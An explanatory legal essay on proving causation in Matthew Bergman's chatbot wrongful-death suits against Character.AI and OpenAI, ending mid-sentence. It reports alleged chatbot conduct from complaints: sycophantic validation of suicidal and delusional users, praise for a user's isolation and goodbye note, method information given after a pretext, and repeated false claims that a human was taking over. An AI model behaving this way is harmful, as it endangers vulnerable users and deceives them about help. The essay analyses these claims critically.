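# Proving causation in Matthew Bergman's chatbot wrongful death suits

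## What are Bergman's chatbot suits, and what must they prove about cause?

Matthew Bergman is a plaintiffs' lawyer who founded the Social Media Victims Law Center, a Seattle firm that sues technology companies over harm it attributes to their products. Since October 2024 the firm has sued the makers of Character.AI, an app where people talk with chatbots that play invented or imitated characters, and of ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot. Many of the plaintiffs are parents or spouses of people who died by suicide after long use of a chatbot. In a November 2025 memorandum, published with the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), the firm says it applies "traditional product liability concepts" to technology companies.

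Product liability law makes a manufacturer pay for injuries that a defective product causes. A plaintiff has to prove that the product was defective and, separately, that the defect caused the injury. When the injury is a suicide and the person was already ill, causation is likely to be harder to prove than the defect. As of early December 2026, none of Bergman's chatbot suits has reached a verdict, so nobody yet knows how a jury will treat causation.

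### The Character.AI suits

Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, filed the first suit in October 2024, after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Bergman's firm represented her with the Tech Justice Law Project, a litigation and advocacy group that has been its partner in most of this work. They sued Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI), its co-founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) lists Garcia's claims, which included product liability, negligence, wrongful death and breach of Florida's consumer protection statute. The two organizations later represented five more families against the same defendants, and in their memorandum they counted six such cases pending in federal courts.

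Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia. The federal court in Florida then dismissed her case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the terms or reopen it for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. Court documents showed that the companies had also agreed to settle suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN report published by Egypt Independent, counts five settled cases, one fewer than the lawyers' count of six. It's unclear what became of the sixth. Settlements usually end with a dismissal with prejudice, which bars a plaintiff from bringing the same claim again, but the CNN report doesn't mention any such dismissals.

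On 12 October 2026, Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11, the form of US bankruptcy that lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganizes or sells itself. The company told the Delaware court that "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" had contributed to its cash shortage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which cites the filings. It hopes to find a buyer by the end of the year and will shut down the platform if it doesn't. A Chapter 11 filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the bankrupt company, but ordinarily not against co-defendants such as Google.

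None of this shows whether a chatbot caused Setzer's death. In a settlement, the family gives up its claim in return for something from the company, and no judge or jury makes a finding. Companies settle when they expect to lose, but also when they might well win and a trial would be expensive or embarrassing. The bankruptcy is no better evidence, because lawsuits cost money whether or not they have merit. The May 2025 ruling that let Garcia's suit go forward doesn't answer the question either, because a judge at that stage takes the complaint's factual claims as true.

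### The ChatGPT suits

On 6 November 2025 Bergman's firm and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven suits in California state courts against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. A third firm, the Lanier Law Firm, joined them on the Shamblin case.

| Suit | User and age | Harm alleged | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Shamblin v. OpenAI* | Zane Shamblin, 23 | Death | Los Angeles |
| *Fox v. OpenAI* | Joe Ceccanti, 48 | Death | Los Angeles |
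| *Lacey v. OpenAI* | Amaurie Lacey, 17 | Death | San Francisco |
| *Enneking v. OpenAI* | Joshua Enneking, 26 | Death | San Francisco |
| *Madden v. OpenAI* | Hannah Madden, 32 | Delusional disorder, suicidal thoughts | Los Angeles |
| *Brooks v. OpenAI* | Allan Brooks, 48 | Delusional disorder | Los Angeles |
| *Irwin v. OpenAI* | Jacob Irwin, 30 | Delusional disorder, suicidal thoughts | San Francisco |

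(The lawyers' memorandum gives Enneking's age as 26 in one passage and 32 in another.) All seven plaintiffs blame the same version of the chatbot, GPT-4o, for harm that arose in or after April 2025. They claim design defect, meaning a flaw in how a product was planned, present in every copy, that makes it unreasonably dangerous. The design choices they attack include the chatbot's lasting memory of intimate details, its humanlike manner and its sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and flatter the user. They also claim failure to warn, meaning that the maker did not tell users of a danger it knew or should have known about.

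Other lawyers brought two prominent suits against OpenAI that are in the same proceeding as Bergman's. Adam Raine's parents sued in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son. The Tech Justice Law Project helped prepare and file that complaint but has since left the case, which Edelson PC, a San Francisco firm, now handles alone. Edelson also brought *First County Bank v. OpenAI* for the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself. Hagens Berman represents the son's estate in a separate federal suit, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Judge Richard Seeborg has refused to dismiss or pause that suit.

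It is harder to tell which of the 2026 suits are Bergman's, because his usual partner, now called Tech Justice Law, also files with other firms. It had already filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California with various co-counsel when it filed four more on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The plaintiffs in the new suits are James Gates, Garrett Works, Mariah Hill and the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. Tech Justice Law announced the Works, Hill and Habib suits together. Bergman's firm is co-counsel on one of those three and McKool Smith on the other two, according to *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (Gibson, 2026).

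### Where the California cases stand

The seven plaintiffs asked California's courts to put their cases, and Raine's, before one judge. OpenAI supported the request, while Raine's father and First County Bank opposed it. Judge Stephen M. Murphy granted the request in an order dated 3 February 2026, which covers 12 cases under the number JCCP 5431. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports 13 cases. The difference is probably *Knowlton v. OpenAI*, which the petitioners had listed for the court but Murphy left out because he had no evidence of proper notice.

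Murphy's order also paused the cases, including any litigation over challenges to the pleadings, until a permanent judge took over. In California the main such challenge is the demurrer, a motion arguing that a complaint fails to state a valid legal claim even if every fact in it is true. The permanent judge, Ethan P. Schulman of the San Francisco Superior Court, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs in August. It has four co-lead lawyers, one liaison and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). There is no public sign so far of a ruling on a demurrer or of a trial date.

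In July the proceeding held about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, thought the litigation could last for years. By 1 December the number of suits was 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The parties already dispute whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would rule out the strictest form of liability. Even if the families won that point completely, they would still have to prove cause, because a demurrer tests only what the complaint alleges.

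### What the law means by cause

In an invented case, Owen is 30 and has had depression for ten years. He loses his job and begins talking to a chatbot every night. The chatbot agrees with him that he is a burden to his family, and when he thinks of telling his sister how bad things are, it encourages him to keep the matter between himself and the chatbot. Four months later he dies by suicide. His sister sues the company, arguing that the chatbot's design made it agree with whatever Owen said.

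She may sue under strict liability without proving that the company was careless, but she must still prove cause. Four of Bergman's seven suits use negligence per se, citing California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. Under this theory, the plaintiff can prove that the company broke a safety statute instead of proving carelessness, but must still show that the breach led to the death.

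She begins with factual cause. A factual cause is something without which the harm would not have happened, or which the law otherwise counts as having produced it. The second part of that definition covers unusual cases, such as the classic one in which two separate fires merge and burn down a house when either would have been enough. In Owen's case the ordinary test applies, which is whether he would still have died if the company had done no wrong.

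To prove causation on the design defect claim, Owen's sister has to show that he would have lived if the chatbot he talked to every night had sometimes disagreed with him and urged him to call her. On the failure to warn claim, she has to show that a proper warning would have led either her or Owen to act differently if they had read it. Evidence that Owen would have lived if he had never opened the app is not quite evidence for either claim.

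California juries decide factual cause using the substantial factor test. The state's official civil jury instruction No. 430 defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. This helps Owen's sister, who can concede that depression and unemployment contributed too. In most cases where the two-fires problem does not arise, judges also tell juries that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. The chatbot's contribution can therefore be smaller than the illness's, provided the harm would not have occurred without that contribution.

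A plaintiff must also prove proximate cause, which means that the factual cause was close and foreseeable enough for the law to attach liability to it. Without this limit, Owen's former employer could be liable, since he might be alive if it had not laid him off. Yet few people would hold an employer liable for a death that followed an ordinary layoff. The chatbot company is in a different position if it knew that some of its users were suicidal and that its product tended to agree with them. California jurors may never hear the phrase "proximate cause", because the state's Supreme Court found the old instruction on it misleading and disapproved it in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991).

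Owen's own decision came between the chatbot's last message and his death. Lawyers call this an intervening act, an event between the defendant's conduct and the harm that also helps cause the harm. Most intervening acts leave the defendant liable. One that ends the defendant's liability is a superseding cause, and courts tend to reserve that label for events that were extraordinary or that the defendant had no reason to expect. The company will say that Owen's act was superseding, and his sister will answer that suicide is exactly what a safer design was meant to prevent. OpenAI raises this dispute in its defenses in the real cases, where it also argues that the person had a pre-existing condition, meaning an illness or vulnerability from before they used the product.

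The last two terms, general and specific causation, come from litigation over drugs and chemicals. General causation means that a product can cause this kind of harm in people, and specific causation means that it caused this harm in this person. Owen's sister must prove both. If she had a study showing that flattering chatbots make depressed people worse, she would still need evidence of what happened to Owen. A harrowing transcript of his last night would not be enough either, because it would not show that words of that kind can lead a person to suicide.

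In its memorandum, Bergman's firm alleges both general causation, that ChatGPT and similar chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users," and specific causation, that Zane Shamblin died as a result of harms ChatGPT caused. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* rightly describes the memorandum as a partisan presentation.

### How sure a jury has to be

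The standard of proof in a civil case is more likely than not, so Owen's sister has to show a probability above 50 percent that the defect was a substantial factor in his death. This is easy to confuse with showing that the chatbot supplied more than half of the reasons for his death, which she does not have to do. A juror who thinks depression was the main cause, but who is 60 percent confident that Owen would have lived if the chatbot had been better designed, should find for her on factual cause.

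Statistics can feed into that judgment in a simple way. Suppose that in a year 10 of every 100,000 depressed people who use a cautious chatbot die by suicide, and that among otherwise similar people who use a flattering one the number is 15. (These figures are invented too.) The relative risk, *RR*, is 15 divided by 10, or 1.5. Five of the 15 deaths are extra, so the chance that any one of them is due to the flattery is

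(*RR* − 1) / *RR* = 0.5 / 1.5 ≈ 33 percent.

On those numbers alone, the sister loses. The probability that the product caused the death exceeds 50 percent only when the relative risk is above 2, which is why courts in drug and chemical cases often look for a doubling of the risk. But the formula is a rough guide. It counts only the extra deaths within the year, so it misses a person who would have died in December anyway but died in March because of the product. It also treats all 15 people as alike, while a jury would have Owen's conversations, his medical records and his sister's testimony to distinguish him from the others.

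General causation is the part of the case that the San Francisco plaintiffs can most easily share. In their memorandum, the lawyers estimate that preparing the first eight suits will take depositions of at least 15 experts, 20 company employees and 25 lay witnesses, and much of that testimony would help every family. Specific causation is harder to share, because what would have happened with a different chatbot is a separate question for each person. Lacey, for example, was 17, and Ceccanti was 48. Coordination allows for these differences because it joins the cases for discovery and motions without requiring a single trial.

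## How do the complaints connect the conversations to the harm?

In the seven suits of November 2025, the plaintiffs allege roughly the same sequence of events:

1. OpenAI gave GPT-4o features that hold a user's attention: lasting memory, a humanlike manner, sycophancy, replies that invite another reply, and constant availability.
2. The user came to depend on the chatbot.
3. The user pulled away from family and friends.
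4. The chatbot affirmed the user's suicidal or delusional thoughts.
5. It kept the conversation going when it should have stopped or brought in a person who could help.
6. The user died or suffered some other serious harm.

The features in the first step come from the lawyers' memorandum in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The later steps and the evidence for them vary from person to person. Zane Shamblin's parents have an unusually long record because his mother got into his ChatGPT account after he died.

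### Shamblin v. OpenAI

Shamblin began using ChatGPT in October 2023 for computer science coursework. He died in July 2025, two months after finishing a master's degree. His parents present their case in Lanier Law Firm's amended complaint, *Shamblin v. OpenAI* (2026). Their claims about the design features are well supported, since much of the evidence comes from OpenAI. The company turned memory on by default. It has acknowledged that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous." It also acknowledged that an April 2025 update, which used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. The parents also allege that OpenAI wanted long sessions, which they infer partly from the replies their son received, but they can prove causation without proving that motive.

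To show dependency, the parents rely on a change in ChatGPT's tone and on their son's own words. In November 2023, when he asked ChatGPT how it was going, it described itself as "just a computer program" without feelings. By December 2024, it greeted him in slang, with a nickname. In July 2025, he wrote that he had interacted more with AI than with people over the past month, and that he used AI apps from 11 a.m. to 3 a.m. every day.

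The evidence of heavy use is good, but the parents have to infer that the design produced it. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and the first slangy reply they quote is from the end of October. They date their son's anxiety and depression to the end of 2024, around when he began spending unhealthy amounts of time with AI products, and it's unclear which came first. A person may turn to a chatbot because he is depressed. The son also used other AI products, so ChatGPT doesn't account for all the hours in those 16-hour days.

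A depression that began in 2024 is also hard to reconcile with the lawyers' starting date for the harm, April 2025. The dates fit better if the harm is suicidal thinking. On 2 June 2025 Shamblin wrote that for "maybe two months" he had not gone a day without thinking about suicide, which suggests the daily thoughts began in early April.

He stopped answering his parents' calls on 4 June and later stopped replying to his siblings. On his mother's birthday he told ChatGPT that he felt guilty for not texting her. It replied that "you don't owe anyone your presence just because a calendar said 'birthday'." His parents saw that his phone had not moved for days and asked the police to check on him. ChatGPT called the visit "violating." When he let his father's call go unanswered on 21 June, ChatGPT called that a "power move."

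These logs show that the chatbot approved of his withdrawal. They are weaker evidence that it started the withdrawal, because he had usually ignored the call or silenced the phone before he told the chatbot about it. On 4 July ChatGPT also offered to help him write a short message to his family, though it praised his isolation in the same conversation. The parents need a jury to infer that he would have picked up the phone if the chatbot had challenged him. They cite an experiment in which people who used sycophantic models became less willing to repair personal conflicts and more convinced that they were right. The experiment gives the inference some support, but its finding is about ordinary conflicts, not people in a suicidal crisis.

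The evidence of validation is much more direct. The parents attached a transcript of their son's last conversation, which lasted more than four and a half hours. He made clear early on that he intended to die, and ChatGPT praised his goodbye note. When he mentioned that he would miss his younger brother's graduation, it replied that this "ain't failure. it's just timing." By the parents' count, ChatGPT told him five times that it loved him and mentioned the crisis line once.

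The transcript also shows that, instead of interrupting Shamblin's final conversation, ChatGPT produced five messages in the last 17 minutes saying that a trained person was taking over, but nobody took over. When a similar message appeared three weeks earlier, Shamblin asked whether ChatGPT could really do that, and it answered that it couldn't and that the message popped up automatically.

To explain this, his parents point to OpenAI's written rules for the chatbot. They allege that until May 2024 the rules required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss suicide or self-harm. Days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced that requirement with an instruction to keep the conversation going, and in February 2025 it took both subjects off its list of disallowed content. In August 2025 the company acknowledged that its safeguards can "degrade" over long conversations. GPT-4o had scored 100 percent on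 a test about self-harm instructions, but the parents infer from OpenAI's later description of its GPT-5 tests that the GPT-4o test used single questions.

The most important inference is that Shamblin would have lived without the conversations. The messages continued right up to his death, but timing alone can't establish that. His parents' best evidence is probably his hesitation. He put off suicide for hours, asked why he was stalling and wrote some version of a final goodbye eight times. They read his remark about the graduation as an attempt to talk himself out of it. Still, some people hesitate for hours and then kill themselves without anyone encouraging them.

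The parents have less evidence of general causation. They propose that chatbots worsen "aberrant salience," a tendency to find great significance in neutral things, which researchers have linked to psychosis. But most of the salience studies they cite concern people with schizophrenia or at risk of psychosis, not chatbot users, and the parents call the chatbot version "under-researched." They also cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is 1.2 million people a week. The estimate suggests how much a safer design might matter, but it doesn't measure how many of these people ChatGPT made worse.

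### How the other deaths differ

Sewell Setzer's case involves an attachment to an invented character. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida recounts his mother's allegations in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). She alleges that he downloaded Character.AI in April 2023, at 14, and talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*. Within a couple of months he was spending more time alone and had quit his basketball team. He wrote in a journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one of the characters. Just before he died, in February 2024, that character asked him to "come home" to her. Those messages don't mention death, unlike Shamblin's last conversation. Garcia argues that her son didn't understand that the character was not real, and that the humanlike design caused his confusion.

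The accounts of Amaurie Lacey, Joshua Enneking and Joe Ceccanti come from the press release that announced the suits (Social Media Victims Law Center, 2025). Lacey had confided in ChatGPT about his depression, but the most important allegation is that ChatGPT hesitated over his question about a method, then answered after he gave an innocent reason for asking. The firm alleges that he used the answer that night. This links the conversation directly to the harm and requires little proof of dependency, though a jury would have to consider whether he would have found the same information elsewhere. He had deleted most of his other chats, so there may be little evidence of how he reached that point.

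Enneking's family also alleges that ChatGPT gave him practical information. Unlike the other families, they allege that he asked what would make the company report a conversation to the authorities. ChatGPT answered that this was rare and usually happened only for imminent plans with specifics. He then described such a plan and, by the firm's account, waited hours for help that never came. If that is right, he was hoping for an alert to a human being, and it's easier than usual to see how one could have saved him. But the firm is inferring his intention from his messages, and he might have described a plan in detail for other reasons.

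The complaint in Ceccanti's case alleges that delusion linked his use of ChatGPT to his death. He had used ChatGPT to help plan a nature sanctuary. It began to answer as a sentient being called SEL and praised his theories about time and reality. He lost his job. When his wife begged him to stop using ChatGPT, he quit abruptly and had a breakdown that put him in the hospital. He improved, went back to ChatGPT and gave up therapy. A friend helped him stop a second time. He died some time later, after a behavioral health center had evaluated him and released him within hours.

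Doctors who suspect that a drug caused a reaction often check whether the patient improves after stopping it and gets worse after restarting it. Ceccanti's history only partly fits that pattern. He relapsed after returning to ChatGPT, but his first breakdown came after he quit, which his widow's lawyers attribute to withdrawal. He also died after quitting again, so there is no final conversation like Shamblin's, and his widow has to prove that the chatbot's effects outlasted his use of it.

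Kristie Carrier sued in June 2026 over the death of Alice Carrier. Tech Justice Law Project's *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026) includes the usual claims of design defect and failure to warn, in both strict liability and negligence, but no separate count for aiding a suicide. Any argument about causation must therefore tie the death to the design or the missing warning.

### Harm without a death

Jacob Irwin, Allan Brooks and Hannah Madden are alive and are suing over harms other than suicide. Tech Justice Law Project says the survivors' harms include involuntary commitment, damage to professional reputation and debt.

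Brooks had used ChatGPT since 2023 for recipes and emails and, according to Social Media Victims Law Center, had no history of mental illness. In May 2025 he began exploring mathematics with it, and it told him he had made a discovery that could break advanced security systems. He asked more than 50 times whether it was telling the truth, and it reassured him each time. His questions are useful evidence of causation because they suggest he was still open to correction. His lawyers also have a message in which an OpenAI support agent described "a critical failure in the safeguards." The agent conceded a fault in the product, but that doesn't establish that the fault caused Brooks's losses.

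Irwin believed he had worked out a theory of faster-than-light travel, and ChatGPT praised it. He lost his job, and by May 2025 he needed inpatient care for mania and psychosis. Crisis responders noted that his fixation on string theory and AI was central to the breakdown. They had no stake in a lawsuit, which makes their notes more valuable than most of the evidence here. But mania often comes with grand ideas, so the fixation could have been a symptom of an illness that was starting anyway.

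Madden's claim links specific advice to specific losses. The firm alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her to quit her job and advised her to overdraw her bank account, and she ended up facing bankruptcy and eviction. She made those decisions herself, so a jury has to consider whether she would have made them without the chatbot.

Survivors can also testify about what they would have done if the chatbot had ended the conversation, which the families of people who died can't do. Michael Lines, who survived a suicide attempt, is suing with Bergman among his lawyers. Tech Justice Law Project's *Lines v. OpenAI* (2026) includes a claim of negligent undertaking, the theory that someone who takes on the job of protecting another person must do it with reasonable care. The jury may doubt Lines's account of how he would have responded, since he has money at stake.

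### What the plaintiffs say would have prevented the harm

According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Shamblins' claims, they propose several safer designs: refusing or ending conversations about self-harm, responding more strongly to crises, and using guardrails that already work elsewhere. Bergman's firm alleges that OpenAI could already detect dangerous conversations, interrupt them and flag them for human review, but chose not to turn those safeguards on. The Shamblins add that OpenAI required ChatGPT to refuse requests for copyrighted material, so the company knew how to write a firm rule.

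A rule that ended the conversation would have mattered on Shamblin's last night, and his parents would have to show that he would then have called someone or waited until morning. A less flattering, less humanlike chatbot would have mattered from late 2024. That would have given his family and doctor months to help, but predicting how those months would have gone takes far more guesswork. The parents don't have to prove every step in the sequence. It would be enough for jurors to believe that a firm refusal in July would have saved him, even if they thought he would have withdrawn from his family anyway.

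Shamblin's parents can also make a rough comparison with an earlier version of ChatGPT. In January 2024, before GPT-4o was released, he told ChatGPT that he struggled with overthinking and had put off finding a therapist, and it encouraged him to see one. But he was in much less distress then and didn't mention suicide, so the exchange can't show how the earlier version would have handled his crisis in 2025.

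The claims about warnings need a different comparison. The Shamblins allege that their son would never have started using ChatGPT if he had known the truth about it. This is one of the weaker points in the complaint because he started in October 2023, when by their own account the chatbot worked as a plain study tool, and it's hard to say what a warning should have told him then. A warning in May 2024, when GPT-4o came out, makes more sense. According to McGuireWoods, the parents also allege that an adequate warning would have made him more skeptical and prompted real-world help.

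Garcia is in a better position on this point because she is the one who would have acted. She alleges that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of its dangers. That is believable because she and Setzer's father took him to a therapist, who didn't know about Character.AI and blamed social media, and later confiscated his phone. But he found the phone five days later and sent his last messages on it, so a jury might wonder whether she could have kept him off the app.

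### The claims under California's assisted suicide law

The families of Shamblin, Lacey, Enneking and Ceccanti base their negligence per se claims on Section 401 of California's Penal Code, which makes it a crime to deliberately aid, advise or encourage another person's suicide. Shamblin's parents also allege involuntary manslaughter, which covers unintended killings that result from a lack of due caution.

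The families would still have to prove causation, but section 401 could shorten the argument. Encouraging a suicide is enough to violate it, so a family could start with the messages from the last night and leave out memory, dependency and withdrawal. The claim doesn't depend on whether ChatGPT is a product. It may also help when OpenAI argues that the user's own act broke the chain of causation, because suicide is what the statute is meant to prevent.

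The families may have difficulty proving that OpenAI acted "deliberately." A California appeals court, in *In re Ryan N.* (2001), read the statute to require active and intentional participation in the events leading to the suicide. A chatbot has no intentions that criminal law recognizes, so the families have to look for intent in OpenAI's decisions. The Shamblins rely on the choice to keep suicidal users engaged and on the false promise of a human being. Those choices might show that the company knew of a danger and accepted it, but that falls short of intending to help anyone die. The parents also allege that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into one week to launch before Google, which sounds more like carelessness. Carelessness fits the manslaughter claim better, but the parents would then have to persuade a civil jury that a software company committed a homicide.

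### Judge Conway's ruling in Garcia

Judge Anne Conway's order of 20 May 2025, in the federal court in Florida, is the only ruling so far that examines one of Bergman's chatbot complaints in detail. She let most of Garcia's claims proceed but dismissed the one for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She held that Character.AI was a product for the purposes of Garcia's claims so far as they arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app." She classed the following as design: the failure to confirm users' ages, the lack of a way to report problems, the characters' human mannerisms and users' inability to exclude indecent content. She treated the sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide as content.

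Conway then wrote that Setzer may have been harmed through his conversations, but "these harmful interactions were only possible because of the alleged design defects." This is the closest she came to addressing factual cause for the design claims, and it is generous to Garcia, because a feature can make a conversation possible without being the reason it did harm. For example, Character.AI was rated for ages 12 and over at the time, so an age check that enforced the rating would have let a 14-year-old in. Garcia would have had to prove that a safer design included a higher age limit, or rely on a different defect.

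AEI, a free-market think tank in Washington, argued in a critique that the central question in the case is whether a chatbot's words caused harm. The argument has some merit because the humanlike manner and the flattery reach the user only as words. If the San Francisco court draws a line like Conway's, OpenAI could argue that the most disturbing parts of Shamblin's transcript are expression and can't count as the defect. His parents would then do better to stress the missing cutoff and the false handoff, which a jury can assess without judging the ideas ChatGPT expressed. But Conway was applying Florida law, and her order doesn't bind a California judge.

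Conway discussed proximate cause directly in ruling on the failure-to-warn claim. Under Florida law, a plaintiff who ignored a warning label or already knew the risk can't blame the lack of a warning. The defendants wanted Garcia to allege that she had a habit of monitoring her son's technology or reading warnings. Conway found no authority requiring that and accepted Garcia's statement that she would have stopped him from using the app. Conway also held that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk, enough to give the defendants a duty of care. She did not analyze whether Setzer's own act was a superseding cause.

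Garcia only had to make her claims plausible at that stage, not prove them. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the internet law professor Eric Goldman warned that early wins like this may offer plaintiffs "false hope". He also thought such suits might overrun the AI industry. Conway noted that discovery might disprove Garcia's allegation that Google had received her son's data. Discovery could also have disproved the allegations about cause, but the parties settled before any jury heard them.

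## Do earlier illness and the user's own act break the chain?

The fullest public statement of a chatbot company's defense on causation is the answer OpenAI filed on 25 November 2025 in the suit by Adam Raine's parents. Edelson PC, not Bergman, represents the parents. An answer is a defendant's formal response to a complaint, and it usually lists every defense the company might want later, including some it may never argue.

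### OpenAI's answer in Raine

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death and says a full reading of his chats supports this. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the company as saying that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The company also says he told ChatGPT that he had shown "multiple significant risk factors for self-harm," including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI complained that his parents had quoted selected chats that needed more context. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, and by mid-December the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed.

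The 100 referrals are a difficulty for the Raines because they suggest that another referral would have made no difference. But they also suggest that ChatGPT kept detecting the danger and the conversations went on anyway, which is close to the defect the parents allege. Their son's years of suicidal thoughts show that he was at risk without ChatGPT, but also that he had lived with that risk for years. In the quoted passage, OpenAI relies on what a 16-year-old told a chatbot about his past. A jury would probably want to hear from doctors and people who knew him.

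OpenAI blames Raine and the people around him as well as illness. Raine told ChatGPT that he had reached out to people he trusted and that they had ignored him, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). OpenAI also cites his failure to heed warnings, as NBC News reported in *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. Futurism quotes OpenAI as saying that his misuse of the product caused or contributed to the harm "in whole or in part." That wording covers both a full defense, in which misuse was the only cause and OpenAI owes nothing, and a partial one, in which misuse was one of the causes and OpenAI owes less.

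The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing." He told Insurance Journal (2025) that OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act."

### What the companies have argued in Bergman's suits

When OpenAI answered the Raines' suit, it had not yet responded to the seven suits Bergman's firm had filed that month. The February 2026 order then paused challenges to the pleadings. So far, no public reports describe an answer or motion in which OpenAI raises earlier illness, misuse or the user's own act against Bergman's clients.

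OpenAI will probably raise all three defenses. In the memorandum published with the San Francisco Superior Court's order, Bergman's firm said it expected the same defenses in all eight cases, including Raine's. The firm was asking for the cases to be coordinated, so it had a reason to stress what they share. Still, OpenAI has little apparent reason to drop arguments that apply at least as well to adults as to a teenager.

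Character Technologies' motion to dismiss in *Garcia* began with the First Amendment, according to teaching slides from George Mason University (2026). Judge Conway's order gives little guidance on illness or suicide.

Under a California law in force since January 2026, a company that developed an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still contest causation and foreseeability and blame other people.

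### Earlier illness

A company can make two arguments from a pre-existing condition, and they lead to very different verdicts. One is that the illness alone caused the death. In the invented case of Owen, the depressed man who had lost his job, the chatbot company would say he would have died even with a better chatbot or none at all. If the jury agrees, the chatbot was not a factual cause of his death, and his sister recovers nothing.

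She would reply that depression and the chatbot can both be causes, and point out that Owen had survived ten years of depression and died four months after the nightly conversations began. This timing helps her case but doesn't prove it, because the job loss came at the same time and depression can deepen without any new cause.

The company's other argument is that, even if the chatbot was a cause, the sister lost less than she claims. An award for wrongful death pays relatives for the financial support and companionship they would have had if the person had lived. If Owen's depression would have kept him out of work half the time, he could have given her only about half as much support. His life expectancy also affects the amount. This argument could greatly reduce what she recovers, but it does not defeat her claim.

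The old rule that a defendant takes his victim as he finds him limits both arguments. Someone who carelessly taps a person with an unusually thin skull must pay for the fracture, even if most people would only have been bruised. Under California's civil jury instruction No. 3928, jurors must award full compensation for the harm the defendant caused, even if a healthier person would have suffered less. So OpenAI can't escape liability by showing that the same messages would not have harmed most users.

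But the thin-skull rule applies only once the plaintiff has proved that the defendant's wrong did some harm. Owen's sister can't use his vulnerability in place of good evidence that a different design would have changed what he did.

Under a related instruction, No. 3927, a defendant pays only for making an existing illness worse, not for the illness itself. This matters most for the survivors. If Jacob Irwin's mania was starting anyway, OpenAI might owe him for a longer or more severe episode but not for the whole illness. Jurors may find it nearly impossible to separate the two. In Colorado, under *Newbury v. Vogel* (1963), a defendant pays for all of the harm if the jury can't separate the worsening from the earlier condition.

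Some plaintiffs allege from the start that a chatbot worsened an existing illness. In July 2026 a California man with bipolar disorder sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions he already had and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. A plaintiff like that gives up the simpler story that a chatbot made a healthy person ill, but his medical records can't contradict his case just by showing that he was already ill.

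In its publicity for the November 2025 suits, Bergman's firm said that Allan Brooks had no history of mental illness. In its memorandum to the court, the firm says that chatbots risk "exacerbating existing mental health issues or contributing to the development of new" ones. These claims are compatible, because Brooks could have become ill for the first time and Amaurie Lacey, who had confided in ChatGPT about depression, could have got worse.

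A bigger problem for the firm is that it describes the injuries so uniformly. The memorandum attributes "AI-related delusional disorder, suicidal ideation, and death" to each of the five people who died, including Lacey and Raine. Delusion is central to the firm's account of Joe Ceccanti's death, but its press release presents Lacey's case as one of depression and dangerous information. OpenAI's lawyers could ask which illness ChatGPT allegedly caused in Lacey, and when. A family that tells reporters there was no earlier illness also takes a risk, because plaintiffs who claim psychological harm usually have to hand over the relevant medical records.

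A user's vulnerability can help the plaintiffs prove proximate cause. The memorandum calls the humanlike design "foreseeably harmful to vulnerable users," and the more such users a company knows it has, the harder it is to argue that their injuries were unforeseeable.

### The user's own act

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Co.* (1881), a passenger hurt in a train collision killed himself about eight months later, and the US Supreme Court held that his own act, not the railroad's carelessness, was the proximate cause of his death. Judges justified the rule on the grounds that suicide was a free choice and, for a long time, also a crime. They doubted that anyone could predict it or reliably say what had led to it. They also worried that ordinary people, such as employers or former spouses, would become liable whenever someone they had treated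 badly died by suicide.

The last worry still has some force. The others look weaker now that psychiatrists treat suicidal thinking as a symptom and companies write safety rules about it.

Courts have made exceptions where:

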